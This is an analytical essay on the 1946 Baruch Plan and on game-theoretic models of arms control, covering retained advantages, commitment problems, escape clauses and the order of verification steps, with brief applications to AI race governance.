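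The modest concession would have answered *Pravda*'s question, but it would not have made the rest of the plan acceptable to the Soviet Union, which objected to nearly every part of it. Gromyko called international ownership of atomic plants "thoroughly vicious" and said it would let the control body interfere in states' internal affairs. An authority that owned plants on Soviet soil would have been just as foreign if the United States had disarmed first. The American monopoly can therefore explain the disagreement over the order of steps, but not the disagreement over control itself.

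### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

Another explanation is that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had ordered a crash program before Baruch's appointment. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on David Holloway and on Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, conclude that he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He did not seem to fear the bomb's destructiveness or an arms race. He expected to catch up, or to compensate with larger conventional forces, and he saw scientific exchange as a way to extract information from the Americans.

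He also had a good alternative to signing. One historian quoted by Wu points out that the Soviet leaders knew they could build a bomb themselves in three or four years. Another says the plan offered them relief from a surprise American atomic attack but required them to give up any early move toward nuclear equality. A government that expected to have its own deterrent by 1949 had little reason to accept those terms.

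If this explanation is right, giving up the advantage would not have produced an agreement and might have been disastrous for the United States. The Americans would have destroyed their bombs in 1946 or 1947, while the Soviets would have continued their program in secret and built a bomb by 1949. This risk is the strongest argument for a conditional advantage-retention clause.

The evidence that Stalin would have refused to trade away the bomb is strong but not conclusive. His crash program shows that he wanted one, but does not by itself show that he would have refused to give it up. The United States had a program too, and at least some of its officials were sincerely offering to give it up. The most direct testimony comes from Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not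 give up atomic weapons".

This second remark complicates the first. If Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, an early American halt might have weakened that reason, although it would not have changed his other motives, such as prestige or security against Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so it is hard to know how much each motive mattered.

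### Foreign inspectors

The Soviet delegation eventually changed its position on the order of steps, but it never accepted inspectors who would live in the country and look for hidden plants. Acheson had foreseen this when John Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, said he would prefer more inspection and less international ownership. Acheson told him that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard.

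Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off that may have made agreement impossible. The United States needed enough access to be sure no secret program existed. But that much access might have endangered the Soviet Union, because inspectors who could find a secret bomb plant could also find other things the government wanted to hide.

Some of those fears were military. Inspectors might have revealed mines and factories to a country that could bomb them, and several prominent Americans did favor attacking before the Soviet Union could obtain atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe name the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. Giving up the retained advantage would have helped with these fears, because a country without atomic bombs is less dangerous when it has a map of Soviet uranium mines.

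The other fears were political. Stalin ruled a closed society, and foreigners who traveled freely and talked to scientists and factory managers might have weakened his control over it. Some Americans hoped for that. John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War who sat on Acheson's committee, suggested that the plan might change Russia's closed society, but Acheson discouraged the idea. American disarmament would not have made this openness any safer for Stalin.

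The retained advantage therefore made the inspection problem worse, but it was not the only cause. An early halt to American bomb-making might have persuaded the Soviet Union to allow somewhat wider access, perhaps to mines and declared plants. The Soviet Union probably would still have refused to let inspectors search the country for hidden ones, which was the access the United States needed most.

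### The quarrel over the veto

Baruch's insistence that no country be able to veto punishment for violations took up much of the negotiators' time, although it may have made little practical difference. Wallace argued that the veto would become meaningless once the treaty was in force, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, including by war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. Bechhoefer thought Baruch had allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because the argument about the veto drew attention away from the Soviet refusal to accept effective control.

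The Soviet government had grounds for seeing the veto as more than a procedural question. The Security Council was full of America's allies, and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the delegation, expected that any international control body would in reality be American. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could have faced a lawful threat of atomic attack as punishment from the United States, which would have been the only country able to carry one out during the transition.

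If the United States had given up its bombs first, the threat of punishment would have been less one-sided, since the Soviet Union had the larger army. But the Soviet delegates also opposed any exception to the veto on principle, and feared that one exception would lead to others. Baruch could have met that objection by dropping his demand for an exception, even while the United States kept its bombs. He had presented the demand to the American public as essential, which left him little room to compromise.

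### Was the American offer sincere?

A government can ask for an advantage as insurance, or because it does not want an agreement and knows that the other side will refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up on international control and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and other officials wanted the Soviet Union to get the blame if the talks failed. Bechhoefer, who did not explicitly question American motives, wrote that by January 1947 American demobilization had gone so far that Soviet acceptance "would leave the United States naked".

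The military figures make this plausible. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Red Army had shrunk from about 500 divisions to 175, while the Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers in Germany, Austria and the rest of Western Europe outside Britain. The atomic bomb was supposed to offset the Soviet advantage in troops, but the United States had fewer bombs than most officials assumed. In January 1946, one group of American war planners assumed a stock of 196, when the real number was about seven. By the end of 1947 it was still only 13.

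By 1948 officials had written this dependence into their planning papers. The National Security Council's 1948 draft, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, called the bomb the major counterbalance to Soviet military power and an important reason why Western Europe felt secure at all. The paper repeated the offer to eliminate atomic weapons once a "fully effective, enforceable system of international control" was operating. It opposed any commitment before then that would prevent the United States from using the bomb in a war.

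An official could hold that view in good faith, because the same condition had been American policy since 1945. By 1948, however, the United States would have needed both working controls and a substitute for the bomb, such as a larger army in Europe. Neither Baruch's plan nor Gromyko's dealt with conventional forces in a way that could have provided such a substitute. Baruch had wanted to negotiate about all weapons, but Byrnes refused to let him.

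The charge of insincerity fits some Americans better than others. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed their plan could work. Congress was more cautious. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. An administration that wanted to disclose more would therefore have needed Congress's consent.

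Under this explanation, it is almost contradictory to ask what would have happened if the United States had not retained its advantage. An administration that no longer wanted an agreement would not have given the advantage up, and if the administration did want one, Congress might have rejected a treaty that surrendered the bombs before inspectors had arrived. The United States probably could not have given up the advantage in 1946 without first deciding how else to defend Western Europe.

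### What a concession might have achieved

Of the five explanations, Stalin's determination to have a bomb and his refusal of thorough inspection are the hardest to overcome. Together they suggest that an American offer to disarm early would have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similar view by asking what would have had to be different for control to succeed. Their examples include a Soviet Union content with junior status, perhaps under a successor to Stalin, or less conflict between the two countries in Europe and Asia. They also think a symmetric bargain would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, which implies that the American lead was an obstacle, even if not the decisive one.

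It might still have been worth the United States offering a smaller concession, which was to freeze its stockpile when the geologists arrived. The Soviet Union would then have had to accept or refuse the survey on its merits. The Americans would have learned more about Soviet intentions from a refusal than they did from three years of argument about stages. The United States would have given up little, since it would have kept its existing bombs and its plants, but its generals would certainly have objected because it had only a handful of bombs in 1946.

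The Soviet test ended the American monopoly, but no agreement followed. This is only weak evidence that the monopoly had not been the main obstacle, because the United States was still far ahead in 1949, with more than 100 bombs. By then the consultants' plan had also lost much of its purpose, because they had designed it to keep any nation from building a first bomb, and two nations now had bombs to give up.

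## How a fallback advantage changes the incentives to join, comply and leave

In 1946 the United States insisted on a fallback advantage and the Soviet Union objected to it. Both positions may have been reasonable. A small two-party model shows how, and also how the advantage affects each party's behavior after it has signed.

### A model with two parties

Each party puts a number on four situations, with higher numbers for the ones it prefers:

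- *a* is the value of an agreement that works
- *b* is the value of its fallback position after a collapse
- *n* is the value of never signing
- *w* is the value of cheating in secret and getting away with it

The incentives also depend on *q*, the probability that the agreement collapses even if this party complies, and *p*, the probability that the other side catches a party that cheats.

A party that signs and complies gets *a* with probability 1 − *q* and *b* with probability *q*. It joins if the average is at least as good as staying out:

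(1 − q)a + qb ≥ n

Once it has joined, it can leave openly and take its fallback position, so it stays only if *a* is at least *b*. It can also cheat. If nobody notices, it gets *w*. If the other side catches it, the agreement ends and it gets *b*. Cheating is therefore worth (1 − p)w + pb on average, which is no better than complying if

p ≥ (w − a) / (w − b)

A party caught cheating gets *b*, so a party with a strong fallback position loses less if it is caught. Inspectors therefore have to catch more of its violations to deter it.

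Suppose *a* is 6 and *w* is 10 for both parties. Never signing is worth 5 to the leader and 4 to the follower. If the agreement collapses, they share a total of 6. Under parity, each would get 3. A conditional advantage-retention clause might instead give the leader 5 and the follower 1, while a milder clause might give the leader 4 and the follower 2.

| Value of a collapse to leader and follower | Leader joins if q is at most | Follower joins if q is at most | p needed to deter the leader | p needed to deter the follower |
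|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (parity) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 and 2 (mild advantage) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 1 (large advantage) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Under parity, the leader is the more reluctant party. It joins only if it puts the chance of collapse at one in three or less, while the follower would accept up to two in three. With the large advantage, the leader always joins, because its payoff from a collapse is 5, the same as from never joining. The follower now joins only if the chance of collapse is at most two in five.

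The clause therefore makes the leader more willing to join and the follower less willing. An agreement needs both parties, so it depends on the lower of their two limits, which is 0.33 under parity, 0.40 with the large advantage and 0.50 with the mild one. With these numbers, a mild advantage is the easiest to agree on because it makes the two parties equally reluctant.

This depends on the follower having a worse alternative to signing than the leader has. If never signing were worth 5 to the follower too, parity would be the easiest to agree on, and the large advantage would reduce the follower's limit to 0.2. The Soviet Union may have been in that position in 1946, since it expected to have its own bomb within a few years.

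The advantage also makes the agreement harder to enforce. Suppose inspectors catch seven violations in ten. Both parties comply under parity and with the mild advantage, but the leader cheats with the large advantage. The follower can predict this before it signs. The chance of collapse is then at least 0.7, and the agreement survives only if the leader's cheating goes undetected. The follower should therefore refuse to sign, even if it sees no other threat to the agreement.

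The leader therefore needs the most monitoring. The American delegation worried about hidden Soviet plants, but on these figures the Soviet Union had at least as much reason to want inspectors at the American plants in Tennessee.

### Is cheating worth the same to both?

That conclusion assumes that *w* is 10 for both parties, which is doubtful. A follower that secretly builds its first bomb escapes a position of weakness, but a leader that hides a few bombs may gain much less, since it could rebuild quickly anyway. If successful cheating is worth only 7 to the leader, a *p* of 0.5 deters it even with the large advantage. If it is worth less than about 6.8, the leader needs less watching than the follower.

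The leader might also have more to gain than the follower. If a technology gives a huge reward to whoever reaches some threshold first, the leader could reach it with the shortest period of cheating because it starts closest. The model does not determine which case applies, because *w* depends on the technology.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a state would gain from cheating in the case of artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. If such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, racing to build it risks a war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Each state would therefore prefer to hold back as long as the other did. They call this a trust dilemma, and their illustrative payoffs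 give each state 10 if both hold back and no more than 2 in any other outcome.

In the model, that means *w* is less than *a*. Inspection would still reassure each party about the other, but it would not be needed to remove a motive for cheating. A retained advantage would still matter to the follower because it would lose more if its trust were misplaced.

Whether *w* is less than *a* depends on what governments believe. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States estimates a 10 percent chance that its superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cares above all about its own survival would then build it. Two governments with the same interests but different estimates of the danger could therefore be playing different games.

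### An advantage that fades

The value of *b* may also change, because a lead such as the American one of 1946 shrinks with time. Suppose the leader's fallback position is worth 5 today but only 3 once the transition is over. The leader gets 5 if it leaves now and can expect (1 − *q*) × 6 + *q* × 3 if it stays until the advantage has gone, so it stays only if *q* is at most one third.

A temporary advantage gets the leader to sign, but postpones its decision about whether to accept parity until the last day it can still leave with its advantage. The leader will stay past that day only if it would have accepted parity in the first place.

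Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. Two parties would both prefer some bargain to a fight, but one of them cannot bind itself to keep the bargain after its position improves. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still has the upper hand. The rising state would like to promise that it will keep its later demands moderate, but nobody can enforce the promise. In Fearon's model the declining state attacks if

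δv₂ − v₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ, between 0 and 1, is higher the more that state cares about the future. Neither state misunderstands the other, and both want to avoid the costs of war. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack, so assurances of goodwill do not solve the problem.

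Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the parties save between them by not fighting. Suppose a war destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are fighting over, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers war when

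Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state tolerates a shift of up to 25 percentage points and attacks to prevent a larger one.

Powell's condition covers any action in which a party gives something up to lock in a share for itself, and he applies it to coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. Leaving an arms control agreement fits this description because the leader, which is the declining state, gives up whatever the agreement was worth by leaving early to lock in its present lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the idea more directly, arguing that commitment problems would contribute to a significant risk of preemptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

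The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell describes another model of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over territory that adds to the military power of whoever holds it. If small concessions produce only small changes in power, the states never fight, even though each concession weakens the losing side further. The side making demands asks each time for just enough to leave the other indifferent between conceding and fighting. Powell shows that war can follow if power jumps at some point, for example because the next piece of land contains a mountain pass.

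Under the 1946 plan, the first disclosures of theory would have reduced the American lead only slightly, but a finished plant on Soviet territory might have cut it from four or five years to one. A leading state that had accepted every earlier step might have refused to allow the plant.

Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) takes this further with a model in which shifts in power never lead to war if states have complete information and can negotiate over the sources of their power. The paper's examples include demilitarized zones and abandoned armament programs.

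A conditional advantage-retention clause can be a bargain of this kind, in which the follower accepts a slower rise so that the leader has less reason to leave. Complete information is a strong assumption, though. In 1946 the Americans did not know how far the Soviet bomb program had progressed, so they could not have known how large a lead they were bargaining over.

### Renegotiating from a stronger position

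The follower also faces a commitment problem. With the large advantage, the leader loses 1 if the agreement collapses, while the follower loses 5. So the leader can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms, and it cannot credibly promise beforehand that it never will.

Suppose the parties renegotiate and split the gains from keeping the agreement equally. A working agreement is worth 12 to the two together and a collapse is worth 6, so they have 6 to split. The leader ends up with 5 + 3 = 8 and the follower with 1 + 3 = 4. Since never signing is also worth 4 to the follower, a follower that foresees the renegotiation will refuse to sign if there is any chance of collapse. With the mild advantage, the follower would end up with 5 and would sign if *q* were at most one third. Under parity, neither party could extract anything from the other, and each would keep its 6.

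Renegotiating the terms in the leader's favor would also shift the greater risk of cheating from the leader to the follower. A leader that gets 8 from the agreement has little reason to cheat, and a *p* of 0.4 is enough to deter it. Deterring the follower, which would then get only 4, requires a *p* of 0.67.

An equal split assumes the parties can trade benefits freely. A treaty that requires everyone to have zero bombs leaves less to bargain over than one that allocates fuel, money or seats on a governing board. The Atomic Development Authority would have had plenty to allocate, including the site of every new plant.

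### Hostages

A promise to behave well would not help the leader much, since a leader that meant to cheat would make the same promise. The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, distinguishes talk from moves, which change the situation by imposing visible losses or risks or by limiting what a party can do later. He also describes two neighbors who each control dynamite in the other's basement and are trying to arrange the switches and detonators so that both are safe. Each neighbor holds the other hostage, but if an arms control agreement leaves only one party armed when it collapses, only that party holds a hostage.

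To restore some balance, the leader could offer a hostage of its own, such as money or property that it forfeits if the other side catches it cheating. Suppose the hostage is worth 3 to the leader. If the agreement collapses for some other reason, the leader still gets 5, so it is still willing to join. But it gets only 2 if it is caught cheating, so the *p* needed to deter it falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The clause therefore weakens enforcement less if the leader keeps its advantage only when it was not at fault.

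Someone then has to decide who was at fault, which is difficult when the parties are already accusing each other. The hostage must also be outside the leader's reach. A plant on the leader's territory does not qualify, because the leader keeps it no matter how the agreement ends.

The party holding the hostage may also overestimate its value to the other side. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how King Stephen of England threatened to kill the young William Marshal, whose father had broken his word. The father replied that he had another son, and the hammer and anvil to forge more. In the model, if the follower thinks the hostage is worth 3 to the leader but it is worth only 1, the follower will consider a *p* of 0.5 sufficient when it needs 0.67.

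Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs enough when a state's survival is at stake. If they are right, hostages can help with ordinary temptations, such as saving money on compliance, but not with the most serious ones.

### Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses

An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend some of its obligations instead of withdrawing. Much of the theory of escape clauses comes from work on trade, where Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that governments want flexibility because they cannot predict the domestic pressures they will face. A rigid agreement may break under such pressure, or governments may refuse to sign it. An escape clause makes the agreement easier to reach and more likely to last, as long as using it is burdensome enough that governments save it for bad times.

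The model gives the same result if suspensions replace some of the collapses. With the large advantage and a *q* of 0.5, the follower expects only 3.5 from signing and stays out. If an escape clause turns two fifths of the collapses into temporary suspensions worth 4 to each party, the follower expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.1 and joins. The leader expects 5.3 and also joins.

Suspension is riskier in arms control than in trade. A government that suspends a tariff cut for a year collects a year of duties and can then restore the cut, but one that suspends a ban on making bombs for a year may build bombs that it still has when the ban resumes. The leader already has plants and trained staff, so it could build more in that year than the follower could. An escape clause open to everyone could therefore add to the leader's advantage.

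With a withdrawal clause, the leader stays as long as *a* is at least *b*. Under parity, it would want to leave only if the agreement's value to it fell by more than 3, but with the large advantage, a fall of more than 1 would be enough. The parties could add an exit penalty of 1, which would keep the leader in until *a* fell below 4. However, the leader would consider the penalty when deciding whether to sign. If it expected to incur the penalty in every collapse, it would join only if *q* were at most 0.5.

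A notice period can help the follower without directly making the leader worse off. If preparing during that time raises the value of a collapse to the follower from 1 to 2, the highest *q* it will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, who have compared exit provisions across treaties, treat such terms as choices that negotiators fit to the problem. In an agreement with a retained advantage, negotiators would need to base the length of the notice period on how long the follower needs to prepare.

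### Bargains in technology races

An agreement can hold even when the parties are unequal. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race between two states toward a "transformative" AI system, one that changes the strategic situation so much that the race ends. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The leading state can share some of what it knows.

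Under one bargain between two states racing to build a transformative system, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, the race resumes permanently. The leader is sure to reach the transformative system first, which makes the bargain more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty than a ban that applies to everyone.

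The leader keeps its advantage, yet for some values of the model's parameters both states prefer the bargain to a race. The bargain holds because the follower does not fall further behind and can always threaten to start racing again. If the leader instead pays the follower to stay out while continuing its own research, the gap widens until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and resumes racing before that point. The leader foresees that too, and in some cases this reasoning extends back to the beginning, so the bargain fails from the start. Stafford and Trager find that payments can still work in other cases, for example when discoveries are slow.

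Under an agreement with a conditional advantage-retention clause, a follower may be able to tolerate a steady disadvantage but not one that grows while it complies. The Soviet Union would have faced a growing disadvantage in 1946 if the United States had kept making bombs during the transition.

Stafford and Trager also describe a "Goldilocks effect". When the stakes are high and the everyday benefits of research are moderate, the leader and follower cooperate only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a follower that is one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader that is three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself, so both cooperate only when the gap is two. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing the race in this example from 4 per period to 1, the leader would not share at any gap, because it no longer had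 enough to fear from a race.

The same can happen in the simpler model. A leader that is very far ahead may put *n* above 6, and it will then refuse to sign whatever its fallback position, unless it expects to gain from the collapse. Stafford and Trager chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the gap of two is not an empirical estimate. They also found that some bargains survive even if one party cannot observe whether the other is complying, though an agreement that restrains both parties may need more inspection than theirs.

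### Does the advantage deter violations or tempt the leader to leave?

Supporters of a retained advantage can argue that it makes an agreement more stable, because a follower that knows the leader can rearm quickly has less to gain from breaking the rules. In the model, the *p* needed to deter the follower falls from 0.57 to 0.44 with the large advantage. If the leader's ability to respond also reduces the value of successful cheating from 10 to 8, the required *p* falls to 0.29. The parties could then manage with fewer inspectors.

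Nuclear strategists have made a similar argument. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, wrote that thinking about arms control had recently begun to treat the ability to retaliate as something to improve. But two countries can both have that ability, so the argument supports keeping a reserve but does not by itself show that one party's reserve should be larger.

Equal and unpleasant fallback positions would deter cheating better, because a party has more reason to comply when a collapse would leave it worse off. The same prospect also gives it less reason to sign. If a collapse were worth only 1 to each party, a *p* of 0.44 would deter both from cheating, but the leader would join only if *q* were at most 0.2.

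Critics of the stabilizing argument can point out that the leader loses little by ending the agreement. With the large advantage it loses only 1, so a crisis elsewhere or a change of government might make it leave. The loss may be even smaller if the leader depends heavily on the technology. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States had no ready substitute for such a technology in Western Europe after the war.

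The cost of the reserve could also weaken the leader's commitment to the agreement. Powell describes a separate route to war in which a state tires of paying for deterrence indefinitely and decides that trying to eliminate the threat would be cheaper. A leader that pays for idle plants and trained staff every year might similarly decide that leaving the agreement would be cheaper.

Reserves can be dangerous in a crisis if using them first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first instead of second improves a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war to both sides, measured as a share of the prize. He doubts that this is often the whole cause of a war. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly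 in striking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such an advantage makes other disputes more dangerous by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

Schelling made a related argument against complete nuclear disarmament, warning of an "urge to preempt" if countries seemed about to rearm. A reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputes that this urge would be irresistible and argues that a world without nuclear weapons would be far more stable than he suggested. The reply is more persuasive when the countries would take about equally long to rearm. If one would finish years before the other, the slower country has more reason to panic at the first sign of rearmament, and the faster one has more reason to think it could win.

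The form of a retained advantage partly determines how much it deters the follower from breaking the agreement and how much it tempts the leader to do so. A leader that needs six months to rebuild its weapons is still well ahead of a follower that needs three years, and it can respond to a violation that inspectors find early. If the leader breaks the agreement, the follower has up to six months to react. A leader with finished bombs in storage has a stronger deterrent, but the follower would get no such warning.

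## How verification and the order of steps decide who is exposed

A step in an arms control agreement is safe for a party only if the time between detection and breakout is long enough for it to respond:

detection time + response time < the other side's breakout time

Response time is how long a party needs, once it is confident of a violation, to stop the violator from benefiting. The party might bomb the illegal plant, bring its own weapons out of storage, or rebuild weapons it has given up. A reserve shortens response time, inspectors shorten detection time, and disclosing technical knowledge shortens the other side's breakout time. Because these changes happen at different points in an agreement, their order can leave a party exposed even if the agreement would not do so once fully implemented.

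### A worked schedule

Suppose the leader has agreed to disclose its knowledge and the follower has agreed to admit inspectors. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the follower needs 24 months to build a weapon on its own, or 12 using the knowledge the leader discloses. The leader needs 18 months to detect a secret program from outside the country, or 6 with inspectors inside it, and then 3 months to respond.

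| Steps completed | Leader detects and responds in | Follower breaks out in | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 24 months | 3 months |
| Disclosure only | 21 months | 12 months | −9 months |
| Access only | 9 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| Both | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |

If disclosure comes before access, a follower that starts a secret program the day after disclosure has a weapon six months before the leader notices. If access comes first, the leader is never exposed. The leader's margin is three months at the start and at the end in both cases, so a leader that examined only the finished agreement would miss the danger.

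The follower has to apply the same rule to the leader. If the leader has finished weapons, its breakout time is zero and no inspection can give the follower any warning. That was already true before the two signed, but the follower's position gets worse if it has to give access first, because it opens its sites while the leader still has its weapons, plants and secrets. If the leader then withdraws, the follower has given up its secrecy for nothing. The Soviet Union faced this prospect in 1946, when the Americans wanted a survey of Soviet uranium first.

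The three-month response time may be optimistic. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If the leader in this schedule needed more than six months to respond, it would be exposed even with both steps complete.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find that a slow response need not prevent a deal if monitoring is perfect and does not itself change the military balance, which seems to make the rule unnecessary. A state that cheated would arm just as fast as it would have without a deal, and its rival would notice at once and respond just as slowly as it would have without a deal. Neither would be worse off than with no deal, and both would save money while the deal lasted.

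This holds for an agreement under which states only refrain from arming. But in the schedule, the agreement itself halves the follower's breakout time, so the leader could end up worse off than if it had never signed. The rule therefore matters most for steps that transfer knowledge or plants, or that require a state to give up weapons it already has.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

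Requiring inspection access first protects the leader only if the follower allows enough of it. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspection thorough enough to show a state is complying may also reveal enough to help an enemy attack it. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model, one state could arm and the other monitors it. In each period the first state can pay a cost *k* to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once. If the attempt fails, the monitor still detects it with probability τ. The first state can be trusted to comply if

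δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *S* is the value a deal creates by sparing the two states an arms race or a war. The monitor can offer most of that value as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the first state would be newly armed than punished, and δ again measures how much the states care about the future. The left side is the reward the first state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

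A state that can arm quickly, or would gain a great deal from arming, therefore needs closer watching. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance less when everyone has a hundred.

Opening more sites raises τ, but it may also improve the monitor's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of openness, the monitor would rather attack, using what it has learned, than keep the deal. No deal is possible if the monitor needs more openness than the monitored state can safely allow.

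In the schedule, the leader must be able to detect a violation in less than nine months once it has disclosed everything. If the follower can safely allow only enough inspection for the leader to detect a violation within ten months, no order of steps will help. If the leader instead withheld some of its knowledge, so that the follower's breakout time stayed at 14 months, detection within ten would be fast enough. Keeping a lead in knowledge therefore reduces the inspection the leader needs. Keeping a lead in weapons makes inspection harder for the follower to accept, as it did in 1946.

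The trade-off is worse for things that are small, quick to make, or similar to civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning them into bombs. Producing the material requires a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Building the bombs is a small job that a state could do at almost any military base, so inspectors would have to visit many bases and would see much else there. The trade-off is also worse for a secretive state, which has more to lose from foreign inspections.

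### Iraq, warships and missiles

By 1996, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, trace this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his survival. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programs without learning how to reach him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

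Between the world wars, governments managed to limit large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and reporters could see it. Other navies could detect a violation and react in time, so the naval treaties met the safe-step rule without inspectors. A state could expand its army or air force more quickly, by calling up conscripts or converting civilian aircraft factories. France wanted these forces inspected, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found how small its stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

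A change in inspection method helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach agreement on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In the first round of negotiations (1980 to 1983), the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept such inspections at their own plants either. In the second round (1985 to 1987), they proposed intrusive inspection of a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were more worried about embarrassment than about military secrets. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

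These cases show that the trade-off can prevent agreement, but not how often it does. Coe and Vaynman chose them to cover different periods and weapons. They calculate that the arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Other explanations also fit some of the evidence. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, for example, Soviet leaders may have found inspections less threatening because they already wanted better relations. Vaynman has since argued in *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book summarized by the New Books Network, that uncertainty from a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

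Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is open to a similar doubt. They conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and it might have continued even after inspectors had found nothing. In the basic model, monitoring also never produces a false accusation, but in 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of false alarms to leave their results intact, though frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

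### The McCloy-Zorin principles

In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on rules for dismantling nearly all of their armed forces. John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, negotiated for President Kennedy, and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet Union. On 20 September Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, sent the General Assembly the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961). Its eight principles are usually named after McCloy and Zorin.

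Three of the principles concern the order of steps and how to check them:

- Disarmament would go in stages with time limits. A new stage would begin only after a review had confirmed the previous one, and once any extra verification it needed was ready to operate.
- The measures would be balanced so that "at no stage" could any state or group of states "gain military advantage".
- An international organization would verify disarmament, and its inspectors would have unrestricted access, with no veto, to every place they needed to see.

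The second of these prohibits states only from *gaining* an advantage and does not specify what should happen to one a state already has, so it does not clearly rule out a conditional advantage-retention clause. Suppose the leader has 1,000 missiles and the follower 400, and both cut by 30 percent, to 700 and 280. The leader still has two and a half times as many, but its lead has shrunk from 600 missiles to 420. The leader could complain that the follower had gained, while the follower could complain that the leader had kept its advantage.

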